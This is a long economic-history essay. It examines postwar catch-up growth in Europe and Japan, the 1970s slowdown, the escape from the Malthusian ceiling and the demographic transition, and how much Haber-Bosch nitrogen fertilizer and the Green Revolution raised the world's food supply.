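A country at 40 percent of the leader's income grows 3.7 percentage points faster than the leader, but at 80 percent it grows only 0.9 points faster. If the leader grows at a steady 2.5 percent, the follower's growth therefore falls from 6.2 to 3.4 percent, even though neither country has become less inventive. Japan closed about 6 percent of its gap each year, faster than in this example, while Britain did not close its gap at all.

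Britain and countries outside the usual sample show that a gap doesn't close by itself. Bergeaud, Cette and Lecat (2015), in *GDP per capita in advanced countries over the 20th century*, studied 17 countries and admit that some convergence was inevitable because they chose countries that are rich today. Their 2018 update adds five others. South Korea caught up quickly from the mid-1950s and Chile from the 1980s, but Brazil and Mexico stayed about as far behind the United States as they had been in 1890. Argentina, which had started near the American level, fell steadily behind.

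Catch-up also involved more than buying machines. In the standard neoclassical growth model, a poor country grows quickly because it has little capital, so each additional machine adds a lot to output. Yet in the 17-country study, TFP contributed more than capital to the growth of Europe and Japan between 1950 and 1974. Crafts and Toniolo, in *Post-war Growth*, likewise consider catch-up central to the Golden Age but not purely neoclassical. The remaining question is what allowed these countries to use American methods much more after 1945 than before.

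### War damage, farms and wage bargains

The most obvious explanation for the boom is recovery from the war. The Hungarian economist Ferenc Jánossy argued that war destroys equipment and disrupts production but leaves most of a country's skills intact. Output then grows unusually fast until it returns to the level those skills can support. In *Post-war reconstruction and the Golden Age of economic growth* (2008), Tamás Vonyó finds that reconstruction explains most of the rapid growth of the main Western industrial countries in the 1950s and 1960s, and that the boom ended because reconstruction was complete. Less developed countries caught up mainly by modernizing the structure of their economies.

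Reconstruction was important at first. Crafts (2018), in *The Golden Age of European Economic Growth*, cites an estimate that West German TFP grew by 5.4 percent a year in the 1950s, and infers that reconstruction may have accounted for up to 3.5 percentage points of that. But in Maddison's estimates, German and Japanese incomes per head passed their prewar peaks in the mid-1950s, and the boom continued for more than fifteen years after that.

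Crafts and Mills, in *Europe's Golden Age*, extended each country's pre-1914 growth trend to see what later income would have been if the trend had not changed. If the boom had merely made up for two wars and a depression, incomes should have returned to that line. With one exception, later incomes in Western Europe were above it. This counts against a simple version of Jánossy's theory, though not against one in which better education had meanwhile raised the level an economy could return to.

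The newness of the replacement machines cannot explain much either. Bergeaud, Cette and Lecat (2017), in *GDP per capita and TFP in advanced countries*, estimate that TFP rises by 3 percent when the average age of equipment falls by a year. In the euro area, the average age varied by only four years over the whole period since 1890, so newer equipment could have added at most about 12 percent to productivity, which rose several-fold during the boom.

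Workers moving off farms helped for longer. Suppose 30 percent of workers are on farms and produce 50 each, while the rest produce 100 each. Average output is 85. If the farm share falls to 10 percent over twenty years, the average rises to 95, and productivity has grown by nearly 0.6 percent a year without anyone getting better at either kind of work. Bergeaud and his colleagues cite an estimate that this shift added about 0.5 percent a year to productivity in France from 1960 to 1979, compared with 0.1 percent in Britain and the United States, where fewer farm workers were left to move.

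That difference explains part of Britain's poor performance, but only a small part of the French boom. The shift off the farms also depended on investment elsewhere to create jobs, so it was not an entirely separate cause.

The economic historian Barry Eichengreen emphasizes a bargain between workers and employers in which unions held back wage demands and firms invested the resulting profits, which raised wages later. Each side had a reason to cheat. A firm could pay the profits out to its owners, and a union could demand a large raise once the firm had made an expensive investment in machines that it couldn't undo. National wage agreements and other postwar institutions made both sides' promises more credible.

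The theory may also explain why Britain was different. Crafts explains that firms have less reason to innovate when workers can later claim part of the profit, and that the problem gets worse when more unions bargain. British firms often faced several unions in the same plant. This explanation is plausible, but one country that fits is weak evidence, and Britain differed in other ways. For example, barriers to competition were already keeping high-cost British producers in business before the war.

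Trade is easier to connect to a date. Spain opened its economy in 1959, and Crafts cites an estimate that the reforms raised growth by one percentage point a year for the next 15 years. The break test independently shows Spanish productivity growth speeding up in 1961, but slowing again in 1966.

These explanations are all compatible with catch-up, since each helps explain why Europe and Japan could close the gap in these decades. How much each contributed is still unsettled, partly because they overlap. In their 2017 paper, Bergeaud and his colleagues tried to explain the twentieth-century TFP waves with schooling, electricity, computers and the age of equipment, but at least half of the variation remained unexplained.

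### Why the boom ended

In his review essay *The Golden Age of European growth*, the economic historian Peter Temin found much more agreement about how the boom began than about why it ended. The usual date for its end is 1973, when oil prices rose steeply. Productivity growth slowed during the 1970s in ten of the 13 countries, and Bergeaud and his colleagues attribute these slowdowns to the oil shock.

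Several of the breaks came too early for the 1973 oil shock to explain them. Productivity growth slowed in the United States and Spain in 1966, and TFP growth slowed in Japan in 1968 and in West Germany in 1969. In a short 2015 summary of their study, Bergeaud and colleagues date the American slowdown to 1969 but still list it under the oil shock. Break dates are imprecise, and Benati (2007), in *Drift and breaks in labor productivity*, puts the American slowdown at the start of the 1970s. Even so, the early breaks suggest that growth was weakening before oil became expensive.

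The oil shock may have determined when the slowdown became obvious, but it cannot explain why the slowdown lasted. If expensive oil had been the main cause, growth should have picked up when oil became cheaper. Oil prices collapsed in 1986 and stayed fairly low through the 1990s, yet productivity growth in the euro area fell from an average of 2.1 percent a year in the 1980s to 1.6 percent in the 1990s and 0.8 percent in the 2000s, according to Bergeaud.

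Catch-up explains the slowdown after 1973 better than a new break does. Under the 4 percent rule, France should have grown by a little under 2.5 percent a year from 1973 to 2001, down from 4.0 percent in the boom, but it grew by 1.7 percent. The rule therefore accounts for about two thirds of the French slowdown, partly because the gap with the United States had narrowed and partly because American growth had slowed.

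Western Europe kept gaining on the United States in output per hour for another twenty years. *Labour Productivity* (Bosquet and Fouquin, 2009) finds that convergence was clear from 1950 to 1973, then gradually slowed, and stopped from 1995. Income per head fell short of the American level because Europeans took some of the gain as leisure and a smaller share of them had jobs. The 17-country study finds that by 1990 many euro-area countries had almost matched American TFP, and most of the remaining gap in income came from working less.

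Japan is harder to explain with the theory, because its catch-up stopped at around 70 percent of the American productivity level. Bergeaud and his colleagues suggest that heavily regulated labor and product markets were part of the reason.

The American slowdown needs a separate explanation, since the United States was the leader and had nobody to catch up with. One possible explanation is Gordon's, that the effects of earlier inventions faded. Bergeaud and his colleagues also cite an estimate that two thirds of the slowdown came from changes in who worked and for how long. As the share of Americans in work rose and working hours fell more slowly, the additional hours added less output than the existing ones. If that estimate is right, much of the slowdown had little to do with technology. However, in a later study of the same database, Bergeaud, Cette and Lecat (2017) still find slower TFP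 growth after 1973 when they allow for schooling and the age of equipment.

### Three senses of singularity

For the United States, the postwar boom was not a singularity in any of the three senses. Figures from Bergeaud and his colleagues show that American productivity growth was already slowing after the war and fell sharply in the late 1960s, which rules out a blow-up. The growth break had come between the wars, and it didn't last. The largest changes in American daily life, such as electric light and piped water, had begun even earlier.

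World product grew by 4.9 percent a year from 1950 to 1973, faster than in any earlier period on record and close to what Roodman's hyperbola would have predicted from the growth of 1870 to 1913. But catch-up weakens as countries close the gap with the leader, so it could not sustain hyperbolic growth, which needs a feedback that strengthens as the economy gets larger.

Europe and Japan also accounted for only part of the world boom. By Maddison's estimates, world output would still have grown by about 4.4 percent a year if total output in Western Europe and Japan had grown only as fast as in the United States. Output in the rest of the world was also growing quickly, partly because of rapid population growth.

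World growth fell to 3.1 percent a year after 1973, well below its rate during the boom but still above its rate before the First World War. So the boom was not a growth break either. It left a lasting gain in the level of output, which is why European incomes ended up above their old trend.

The transformation sense of "singularity" comes closest to fitting the postwar boom. Japanese income per head rose sixfold between 1950 and 1973, and few societies have changed so much within one working life. But the average Japanese income in 1973 was roughly what the average American income had been around 1960. In 1950, Japanese people could look to the United States to see how cars, refrigerators and television would change daily life, though nobody could be sure whether, or how soon, Japan would reach that standard of living.

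## Whether population limits were lifted

For most of history, better technology led to larger populations rather than higher incomes. This was the effect of the Malthusian ceiling, which the economist Thomas Malthus described in 1798. If the Second Industrial Revolution or the mid-century boom removed this ceiling, it ended a condition roughly as old as farming, which would be a better reason to call it a singularity than an extra percentage point or two of growth.

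### How the ceiling worked

In *The Logic of the Malthusian Economy*, the economic historian Gregory Clark derives the ceiling from three assumptions. The birth rate rises with income, the death rate falls with income, and income per head falls as population grows, because the amount of land is fixed. A farmer alone on fifty acres would graze cattle with little tending. With a second worker, the farm could keep dairy cows. With several more it could grow grain, and with many more it could grow vegetables and weed them by hand. Each extra worker adds to the farm's output, but less than the one before.

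Births then equal deaths at only one level of income, and the economy always drifts back to it. Suppose this income is 100, with 35 births and 35 deaths a year per thousand people, and a better plow raises it to 110. Births rise to 36 and deaths fall to 33, so population grows by 0.3 percent a year. Each family has less land than its parents had, and income falls. If population counts at half weight, as in DeLong's index, half of the gain is gone after about 43 years. Income eventually returns to 100, with 21 percent more people.

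In the model, long-run income depends only on how births and deaths respond to income, not on technology. That income can be well above subsistence. A day's pay for an English farm laborer bought about eighteen pounds of wheat in 1400 and nine in 1650, and population was stable both times, though two pounds a day would have kept the laborer fit for work. The model also implies that if better sanitation reduces deaths at every level of income, population grows until people are poorer than before.

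### The arithmetic of escape

With population at half weight, the growth of income per head is

growth of income per head = growth of technology − ½ × growth of population

Income therefore stays constant when population grows twice as fast as technology. In DeLong's book, technology grew by 0.45 percent a year before 1870, so population growth of 0.9 percent a year would hold income constant. In lecture notes from 2026, DeLong puts the rate for 1775–1875 at 80 percent a century, or about 0.6 percent a year, which raises the required population growth to 1.2 percent. The populations of many countries have grown faster than that.

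After 1870, technology grew by 2.1 percent a year. Population would have had to grow by 4.2 percent a year to absorb that growth, doubling every 17 years. The highest recorded growth rate for world population is half as high, 2.1 percent in 1968, according to Open Philanthropy. Growth of 4.2 percent is close to the biological limit. It would take a birth rate above 50 per thousand and a death rate of around 10. Clark reports birth rates that high for only a few countries, such as Niger and Uganda, and a death rate that low normally requires modern medicine.

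The half weight is a guess, but this conclusion holds even at full weight, which is least favorable to DeLong. At that weight, population would still have had to grow by about 2.8 percent a year from 1870 to 2010 to keep income per head at its old level.

The introduction to DeLong's book gives figures for longer periods, from which the share of progress that population growth absorbed follows.

| Period | Technology multiplied by | Population multiplied by | Income per head multiplied by | Share of progress absorbed |
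|---|---|---|---|---|
| AD 1–1500 | 1.7 | 2.9 | 1.0 | all |
| 1500–1870 | 2.3 | 2.6 | 1.4 | 57% |
| 1870–2010 | 21.5 | 6 | 8.8 | 29% |

The first row is weak evidence, because estimates of ancient incomes are mostly guesses. The second conflicts with DeLong's claim that shrinking farms cancelled "the overwhelming bulk" of technical improvement between 1500 and 1870. On his own index, they cancelled a little over half, and income per head rose by about 40 percent. Population limits were therefore already weakening before 1870, where he places the break.

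### Two changes, eighty years apart

The next table uses Maddison's estimates. Growth is in percent a year since the previous date.

| Year | World population, billions | Population growth | Income per head (1870 = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1820 | 1.0 | – | 77 |
| 1870 | 1.3 | 0.4 | 100 |
| 1913 | 1.8 | 0.8 | 174 |
| 1950 | 2.5 | 0.9 | 241 |
| 1973 | 3.9 | 1.9 | 466 |
| 2001 | 6.1 | 1.6 | 690 |

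Figures for earlier dates are much less certain. Clark puts the population in 1800 at 770 million. It would have had to grow 1.5 percent a year to reach Maddison's figure for 1820, so at least one of the two figures must be wrong.

After 1870, population and income per head both grew at least twice as fast as before. In a Malthusian economy, faster population growth should have held back income per head. Death rates also fell, but mainly in rich countries.

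Mortality in poor countries fell steeply after 1945, when antibiotics, vaccines and insecticides reached them. Birth rates there stayed high for a couple of decades, and world population growth doubled. *Ecology of the Anthropocene signals hope for consciously managing the planetary ecosystem* finds that growth in these years exceeded even its accelerating 12,000-year trend. On Conversations with Tyler, DeLong put preindustrial life expectancy at about 30 years. World life expectancy was about 65 by 1995, and by 2024 it was 73.3, according to the UN Population Division's *World Population Prospects 2024*.

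The postwar years were the most severe test of the ceiling. Medicine cut deaths at every level of income, which makes people poorer in Clark's model. At half weight, population growth of 1.9 percent a year should have reduced annual income growth by about one percentage point. Yet world income per head grew by 2.9 percent a year, faster than in any earlier period. Catch-up in Europe and Japan explains some of that growth, but by Maddison's estimates income per head grew by about 2 percent a year even in Africa, where population was growing faster than in the world as a whole.

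The world economy could not have sustained population growth at the postwar rate without a fall in income per head until after 1870, some eighty years before that growth came. Between 1820 and 1870, DeLong's index of technology grew by about 0.7 percent a year on Maddison's figures. Had population grown at its postwar rate, income per head would have fallen by about 0.2 percent a year. Between 1870 and 1913, the index grew by 1.7 percent a year, and income per head would have risen by 0.7 percent a year even with postwar population growth.

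This is better evidence for DeLong's date than the average growth rates are, but it has two weak points. If the right weight for population is below about a third, the economy of 1820–1870 would have passed too. The calculation also assumes that the extra people would have had no useful ideas, which Kremer would dispute.

### Earlier escapes in England and Germany

Many historians would say that England escaped population limits well before 1870. Clark dates the first sustained rise in English real wages to the 1820s. By DeLong's own figures, a day's pay for an unskilled London worker bought about 3,000 calories of bread in 1600, 4,000 in 1800 and 5,000 in 1870.

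But Clark attributes much of the early rise in wages to events outside English industry. Victory over Napoleon lowered taxes, and cheap food and raw materials arrived from abroad. A country that imports food uses other countries' land, which the world as a whole cannot do. Even in 1870, 5,000 calories was barely enough for two working adults, let alone a family, and buying that much food left nothing for rent.

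Germany is harder to dismiss, because it still exported wheat for much of this period. *From Malthusian Disequilibrium to the Post-Malthusian Era* combines German records of births, deaths and real wages from 1730 to 1870. In the eighteenth century, population grew even as real wages fell. From 1816 on, higher incomes still led to faster population growth in the short run, but a larger population no longer reduced living standards, because technology improved as the population grew. The change came quite suddenly around 1810, perhaps helped by the political upheaval of the Napoleonic Wars.

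Some countries therefore began to escape population limits two generations before 1870. This fits the world figures, which show income per head already growing by 0.5 percent a year between 1820 and 1870. From 1870, world output grew comfortably faster than population.

### Why birth rates fell

Modern incomes are explained by both faster technology and the demographic transition, in which death rates and later birth rates fall as countries grow richer. In DeLong's account, a typical preindustrial woman had six live births, but only about two of the children lived to have children of their own. If medicine raises the number of survivors to four, the population doubles every generation. Once women have only about two children each, the population levels off.

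*Two universal pathways in demographic transition* distinguishes what demographers call the first transition, a fall to two children per woman, from the second, a fall to still lower levels. World fertility was about 5 births per woman in 1950, according to the IMF's *The Debate over Falling Fertility* (2025). It had fallen to 3.3 by 1990 and is now about 2.3 by the UN's estimate.

The economist Gary Becker attributed the fall in birth rates to the rising cost of children. Raising a child takes time, mostly the mother's, and the family gives up more income for each hour as her wages rise. Richer parents also spend more on each child, which makes having another more expensive. Oded Galor objects that birth rates in Western Europe began to fall at about the same time in countries with quite different incomes, so the level of income cannot explain when the decline began.

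Galor and David Weil emphasize education. When technology changes quickly, schooling pays better, so parents have fewer children and educate each of them longer. Those children then speed up technological change further. Galor connects this with the later stage of industrialization, when industry needed more educated workers, which would make the Second Industrial Revolution a cause of the fall in births. *Education rather than age structure brings demographic dividend* cites studies of Prussia and Ireland in which more schooling reduced fertility and lower fertility increased schooling.

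DeLong accepts Galor's date but reverses the order of causes, as the podcast host Ilari Mäkelä points out in DeLong's *The Birth of Modern Prosperity* (2024). In DeLong's account, inventors, corporations and globalization transformed the economy first, and schools and families changed in response. Evidence that schooling and fertility affect each other does not show what started the loop, so it cannot decide between Galor's account and DeLong's.

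A third explanation is that parents needed fewer births once more of their children survived. *A Model of Historical Evolution of Output and Population* (Bar and Leukhina, 2005) uses a model to estimate that lower mortality among the young accounts for 60 percent of the fall in England's fertility rate. But lower child mortality does not by itself explain why population growth slowed, because parents who want two surviving children will still end up with two, even if they have fewer births. To explain the slowdown, one has to add that parents used to have extra children as insurance, or that they came to want smaller families.

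None of these theories fits the latest declines well. Fernandez-Villaverde and Norrick (2026), in *Terra Incognita*, studied 236 countries and territories since 1950 and found that fertility has recently fallen most outside the rich countries, and most among women with little money or schooling. If rising wages and longer schooling were the main causes, one would expect the opposite. They conjecture that societies built around large organizations and formal credentials make it hard to have a third child and easy to have none. This conjecture is vague, and the recent declines don't show that Galor is wrong about the nineteenth century, but they do make it hard to believe that one mechanism explains the whole transition.

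### A higher ceiling and less pressure on it

The statement that humanity escaped the Malthusian ceiling combines two claims. The first is that technology, most famously synthetic nitrogen fertilizer, raised the ceiling by letting the same land support more people at a given standard of living. The second is that population stopped growing to meet the ceiling, because higher incomes no longer led to larger families. If only the first were true, prosperity would end once population caught up with technology.

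If technology had stopped improving in 1913 while population kept growing at 0.8 percent a year, income per head would have fallen by 0.4 percent a year, assuming that each 1 percent rise in population lowers income per head by 0.5 percent. It would have returned to its 1870 level after about 140 years, with some 5.4 billion people alive. The limit on population was much higher in 1913 than two generations earlier, but population was still growing toward it.

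The UN's latest projection, from July 2024, has world population rising from 8.2 billion in 2024 to a peak of about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, then falling slightly to 10.2 billion by 2100. If technology stopped improving today, population growth up to that peak would reduce income per head by about 11 percent, and the pressure on incomes would then ease.

Even that peak may be too high. The UN gives an 80 percent chance that population will peak this century, up from around 30 percent a decade earlier. Nearly four fifths of the growth it expects by 2054 comes from the large number of young people already alive, not from high fertility. Fernandez-Villaverde and Norrick think the world is probably below replacement fertility already. In their model, population peaks at 9.0 billion in 2056, according to a Chinese news report, 红星新闻's *新研究：2026年全球生育率或首次跌破更替水平，人口峰值将提前至2056年* (2026). With that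 peak, the loss of income would be under 5 percent.

Population pressure began to ease long after the limit on population rose. The world population growth rate peaked in 1968, near the end of the mid-century boom and almost a century after 1870. Its decline since then is strong evidence against a blow-up, because von Foerster's hyperbola and Kremer's loop both require growth to speed up as population rises, and it has slowed instead. The decline also rules out a growth break in population, since the growth rate is now less than half its peak.

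The evidence for a growth break is stronger for income per head. It has grown for two centuries at rates that no earlier era sustained worldwide. But the growth rate rose in steps, around 1820, 1870 and 1950, and no single short period contains most of the increase.

The case for a transformation is much stronger. DeLong estimates that a typical woman spent about twenty years pregnant or breastfeeding in the agrarian age, and about four by 2010. The share of people in extreme poverty fell from roughly 70 percent in 1870 to under 9 percent.

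Malthus and David Ricardo, the leading economists of the early nineteenth century, did not foresee this. They expected growth to produce only a larger population at the same income. In DeLong's reading, John Stuart Mill still thought in 1871 that the only way to escape this outcome was for the government to forbid people to have children they could not support and educate. China later restricted births by law, but in most countries fertility fell without such a prohibition.

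## How far fertilizer raised the food limit

Synthetic nitrogen fertilizer is the most famous technology that raised the Malthusian ceiling. Fritz Haber and Carl Bosch developed it in Germany in the last years of the Second Industrial Revolution, but farmers used little of it until the mid-century boom, so it can partly be credited to both periods.

### Nitrogen before 1913

Plants need nitrogen to make protein, and people get their protein from plants or from animals that ate plants. Nitrogen makes up 78 percent of the air, but the two atoms in each molecule are bound so tightly that plants cannot use it. Bacteria in the roots of peas, beans and clover can split the molecule, and lightning splits a little more. Every harvest removes nitrogen from the field, and yields fall unless the farmer replaces it.

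Farmers restored nitrogen to the soil mainly with legumes and manure. Nineteenth-century Paris collected a million metric tons of horse manure a year for its market gardens, according to American Scientist (2001). From about 1850, ships carried guano (seabird droppings) from islands off Peru to distant ports. By 1870 they had moved some 20 million tons, and the deposits were gone. Nitrate from the Chilean desert replaced guano, along with some ammonia recovered from coal at gasworks and coke ovens.

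These sources still supplied very little of the nitrogen that crops used in 1900. The geographer Vaclav Smil (1999) calculates in *Long-Range Perspectives on Inorganic Fertilizers in Global Agriculture* that the world's crops took up about 11 million tonnes of nitrogen that year. Chilean nitrate and coke-oven ammonia together contained less than 0.4 million tonnes, and crops absorbed less than half of that.

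In his 1898 *Address of the President before the British Association*, the chemist William Crookes warned that the world would run short of wheat. Wheat covered 163 million acres and yielded 12.7 bushels an acre on average. He thought farmers could add at most 100 million acres, which would feed the growing number of bread-eaters only until 1931. The alternative was to raise the average yield to 20 bushels an acre.

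Crookes estimated how much fertilizer was needed from a trial at Rothamsted, an English research farm. A field there had yielded 11.9 bushels an acre over thirteen years without manure. Over the next thirteen, with 560 pounds of nitrate a year and other minerals, it yielded 36.4 bushels. That was one extra bushel for every 23 pounds of nitrate, so raising the world's yield by 7.3 bushels an acre would take about 12 million tons of nitrate a year. At that rate, he expected the Chilean deposits to last no more than four years. "It is the chemist who must come to the rescue," he said, by making fertilizer from the air.

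The shortage did not arrive when predicted. Around 1930, grain farmers were struggling with low prices, even though American wheat yields were still only about 13 bushels an acre. The United States, at least, had avoided a shortage without needing chemical fertilizer to raise yields.

### How the process works

The Haber-Bosch process combines nitrogen from the air with hydrogen to make ammonia:

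N₂ + 3H₂ → 2NH₃

The early plants got their hydrogen from coal and steam, and modern ones mostly get it from natural gas. Hydrogen and nitrogen react very slowly when cold. Heating them to around 500°C speeds up the reaction, but also makes ammonia break down back into these gases. High pressure counteracts this, because the reaction turns four molecules of gas into two, which take up less space. A metal catalyst speeds up the reaction without being used up, making it fast enough at a temperature where some ammonia survives.

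Even so, only a small part of the gas combines each time it passes over the catalyst. The plant cools the mixture until the ammonia turns liquid, drains it off and sends the remaining gas back over the catalyst. If a tenth of the gas combines on each pass, more than half has become ammonia after seven passes and 90 percent after 22.

Haber filed his patent on ammonia synthesis on 13 October 1908, as Erisman, Sutton, Galloway and colleagues (2008) recount in *How a century of ammonia synthesis changed the world*. The following July, he showed chemists from the company BASF an apparatus that used an osmium catalyst at 200 atmospheres and made about a pint of liquid ammonia in five hours. Smil (1999) writes in *Nature* that such pressures alarmed BASF's head of laboratories, since a vessel at seven atmospheres had blown up there just the day before he heard of them.

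Bosch, who led nitrogen research at BASF, made the process work on an industrial scale. His first steel tubes burst within a week, because hot hydrogen removed carbon from the steel and left it brittle. He put a thin lining of soft steel inside a strong perforated jacket, so the lining held the gas and the jacket bore the pressure. His team also found a cheap iron catalyst to replace the osmium. The first plant, at Oppau, began production on 9 September 1913, less than five years after the patent.

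### Output over the century

By 1914, Oppau was making 20 tons of nitrogen a day, or about 7,000 tons a year. That was less than a thousandth of what the world's crops had taken up in 1900. Much of the early growth in capacity came from the two world wars, since explosives need nitrogen too. According to CropWatch's *Fertilizer History P3*, American farmers used little chemical fertilizer before the Second World War because it was expensive, they had no machines for spreading it, and few people knew how much to apply or when.

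The table shows how much nitrogen farmers applied as synthetic fertilizer. The 1950 figure follows from Smil's estimate that use was 23 times as high in the late 1990s as in 1950. The next two figures are from Smil's *Nitrogen and food production* (2002), and the last is from Erisman and colleagues.

| Date | Nitrogen applied, million tonnes a year | Average growth since previous date |
|---|---|---|
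| 1950 | 3.7 | – |
| Late 1980s | 80 | 8% a year |
| Late 1990s | 85 | under 1% a year |
| 2005 | 100 | 2% a year |

Total ammonia production is higher, because about a fifth of it goes into explosives, plastics and other products. It reached 99 million tonnes of nitrogen in 1988 and fell to 92 million in 1993, according to USGS's *Nitrogen (Fixed)—Ammonia Statistics* (2007). The agency's later table, *Ammonia*, lists 145 million tonnes for 2015. Growth from 1988 to 2015 averaged only about 1.4 percent a year.

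Nearly all the synthetic nitrogen of the twentieth century was made in its second half. GRID-Arendal's *Production of nitrogen fertilizer in relation to world population* puts the total for 1950 to 2000 at more than 2 billion tonnes. Production of 4 million tonnes a year from 1913 to 1949, far more than was actually made in the early years, would have added only about 150 million. Synthetic fertilizer's share of the nitrogen on Chinese farms rose from less than 2 percent in 1950 to 75 percent by the late 1990s.

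### How many people depend on it

Smil estimates that about 40 percent of the people alive at the end of the century depended on the process, by tracing the nitrogen in their food back to its sources. In the mid-1990s, the protein available for people to eat contained 24.5 million tonnes of nitrogen a year, of which 21 million came from cropland, directly or through animals. Synthetic fertilizer supplied about half the nitrogen in harvested crops, with a likely range of 44 to 51 percent.

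| Where the nitrogen in food came from | Million tonnes a year | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Crops, from synthetic fertilizer | 10 | 41% |
| Crops, from other sources | 11 | 45% |
| Pasture, fish and other aquatic food | 3.5 | 14% |
| Total | 24.5 | 100% |

The share of protein that came from synthetic fertilizer is not the share of people who would starve without it, because rich countries ate far more protein than they needed and fertilizer mostly gave them extra meat and milk. Smil therefore repeated the calculation for low-income countries. Synthetic fertilizer provided about 55 percent of the nitrogen reaching their fields, and crops provided 92 percent of their protein, so about half the nitrogen in their diets came from synthetic fertilizer. That was enough to feed 2.2 billion people, again close to 40 percent of humanity, and these people had little protein to spare.

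The budget may overstate or understate synthetic fertilizer's contribution. It credits each source in proportion to the nitrogen it supplied, although the last kilogram on a well-fertilized field adds less to the harvest than the first. Removing half the nitrogen would therefore reduce the harvest by less than half. But some of the other sources depend on synthetic fertilizer. Our World in Data's *How many people does synthetic fertilizer feed?* (2017) points out that farmers have so much manure today partly because synthetic fertilizer grew the feed for their animals.

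Smil's second method extrapolates from the farming of 1900 instead of tracing nitrogen. In 1900, farmers with almost no synthetic fertilizer fed 1.625 billion people from 850 million hectares, or 1.9 people per hectare. At that rate, the 1.5 billion hectares farmed in the late 1990s would have fed about 2.9 billion people, or 3.2 billion with grazing and fishing included. The larger figure is 53 percent of the late-1990s population, and it assumes the poor diets of 1900. On the average diet of the 1990s, the same farming would have fed only 2.4 billion, or 40 percent.

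In the nitrogen budget, 40 percent of people depend on fertilizer. The second method also gives a figure of 40 percent, but this is the share of people that old-style farming could feed on modern diets. The other 60 percent depend on what has changed since 1900. This share is higher than the nitrogen budget's partly because those changes include better seeds and machines as well as fertilizer.

Erisman and colleagues estimate that a hectare of arable land supported 1.9 people in 1908 and 4.3 in 2008. This growth of 0.8 percent a year again combines every improvement in farming, but it leaves out the additional people fed by farming more land. By Smil's figures, population grew 3.7-fold over the twentieth century, while cropland grew about 1.8-fold and people per hectare about 2.1-fold. More land therefore accounted for over 40 percent of the population growth.

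To isolate the effect of fertilizer, Erisman and colleagues assume that other improvements would have raised productivity by 20 percent between 1950 and 2000 without extra nitrogen. On that assumption, fertilizer fed 44 percent of the world's people in 2000 and 48 percent in 2008. These estimates agree with Smil's, which is reassuring, but they depend on the 20 percent figure, which is a guess.

### What could have replaced it

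These estimates compare the actual world with one where farmers got no synthetic nitrogen and did nothing about it. In practice, they would have looked for substitutes.

Growing more legumes would have helped a little, but in late nineteenth-century Western Europe they typically yielded less than half as much as staple cereals, according to Our World in Data, and people tend to eat fewer of them as they get richer. Farmers could also have grown clover and plowed it in, but this would have taken land out of food production for a season. Crookes warned that land planted too often with clover becomes "clover sick" and barren. Recycling more manure and sewage would have kept nitrogen on the farm but wouldn't have added any new nitrogen.

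Farming more land is a better answer in principle, since it had already fed much of the century's growth. But at the productivity of 1900, feeding six billion people on the diets of 1900 would have taken about 3 billion hectares, twice the area actually farmed. Modern diets would have required about two and a half times the actual area. The true requirement would have been even higher, because the best land was already in use.

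Eating less meat saves less nitrogen than one might expect. According to Smil, if everyone shared food equally and ate a frugal but adequate diet, the harvest could be about 10 percent smaller, but ammonia would still have to supply at least a third of the nitrogen in crops. He thinks such a world is extremely unlikely.

Cutting waste has more potential. Farmers applied about 100 million tonnes of synthetic nitrogen in 2005, but people ate only 17 million tonnes of nitrogen from all crops, dairy and meat. Cereal growers recovered about 80 percent of the nitrogen they applied in 1960, when they used little, but only about 30 percent in 2000. If crops could capture 50 percent more nitrogen from every source, the sources other than synthetic fertilizer could supply about three quarters of what crops now take up, instead of about half. That is optimistic, because some of the manure would disappear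 along with the fertilizer, and farmers can control the timing and dose of fertilizer far better than those of manure or decaying clover. Still, it suggests that a world without cheap nitrogen would have fed noticeably more people than the simple estimates imply.

Someone else might also have learned to make nitrogen compounds from the air. Crookes proposed burning nitrogen with electricity from Niagara Falls, and estimated that a ton of nitrate would cost £5, compared with £7 10s for the Chilean kind. But the laboratory figures he used imply about 300 gigajoules of electricity per tonne of nitrogen, while the best ammonia plants of the late 1990s needed about 33 gigajoules of natural gas. Probably only rich countries could have afforded fertilizer made his way. More likely, another chemist would have synthesized ammonia a few years later, since several of the best physical chemists of the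 day had tried. Haber and Bosch may have made cheap nitrogen available a decade or so sooner, at a time when farmers were still using very little of it.

### Seeds, water and machines

In the 1960s, plant breeders in Mexico and the Philippines released new varieties of wheat and rice that started the Green Revolution. *Two Blades of Grass* (Gollin, Hansen and Wingender, 2021) measured the effect of such varieties in 90 developing countries. High-yielding wheat and rice reached most of these countries in 1965, maize soon after, and many beans, minor grains and root crops only in the 1970s, 1980s or later. The study compared crops that already had new varieties with crops that did not, within the same country and year, to remove the effects of weather and of any general improvement in a country's farming. It found that the new varieties raised yields of food crops by 44 percent between 1965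 and 2010.

If seeds could have done this without extra nitrogen, the 20 percent that Erisman and colleagues allow for other improvements is too low. Replacing it with 44 percent would cut the share of people who depended on fertilizer in 2000 from 44 to about 33 percent. But the new varieties owed much of their success to fertilizer. Traditional wheat and rice plants are tall, and heavy fertilizing makes their grain so heavy that the stalks fall over. The new plants were short and stiff enough to carry the weight. If farmers gave extra fertilizer mainly to the new varieties, the method counts the fertilizer's effect as part of the seeds' 44 percent.

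Fertilizer, better seed and irrigation raised yields together, so the gain cannot be divided neatly among them. In 1950, American corn received less than 8 kilograms of nitrogen per hectare and yielded under 2.5 tonnes. By the late 1990s it received 140 kilograms and yielded 8 tonnes, but over the same years farmers also finished switching to hybrid corn. The Rothamsted trial shows that fertilizer could triple yields even with nineteenth-century seed, though on a field depleted by thirteen unfertilized harvests. Irrigation mattered as well. The Green Revolution brought its fastest gains in Asia's irrigated rice areas and in the main wheat regions of Asia and Latin America.

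Gollin and colleagues also tested whether more food led to more people, as Malthus would have predicted, and found that it led to fewer. They estimate that if the Green Revolution had come ten years later, developing countries would have had 223 million more people in 2010, and income per head would have been 17 percent lower. This casts doubt on the headline of Smil's essay, which calls ammonia synthesis the "detonator of the population explosion". The population grew mainly because death rates fell, and fertilizer made it possible to feed the additional people.

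U.S. farming became more productive in many ways at once. *The Drivers of U.S. Agricultural Productivity Growth* (Pardey and Alston) reports that the number of consumers per farm rose from 13 in 1900 to 159 in 2017. A longer study, *Unpacking the Agricultural Black Box* (Pardey and Alston 2024), finds that farm productivity grew 0.83 percent a year from 1910 to 1950, 2.12 percent from 1950 to 1990 and 1.16 percent from 1990 to 2007. Its measure of productivity resembles TFP but also counts land and materials, including fertilizer, as inputs. If a farmer spends $10 more on fertilizer and harvests $10 more corn, this measure does not rise, so the growth rates leave out part of what fertilizer added to the food supply.

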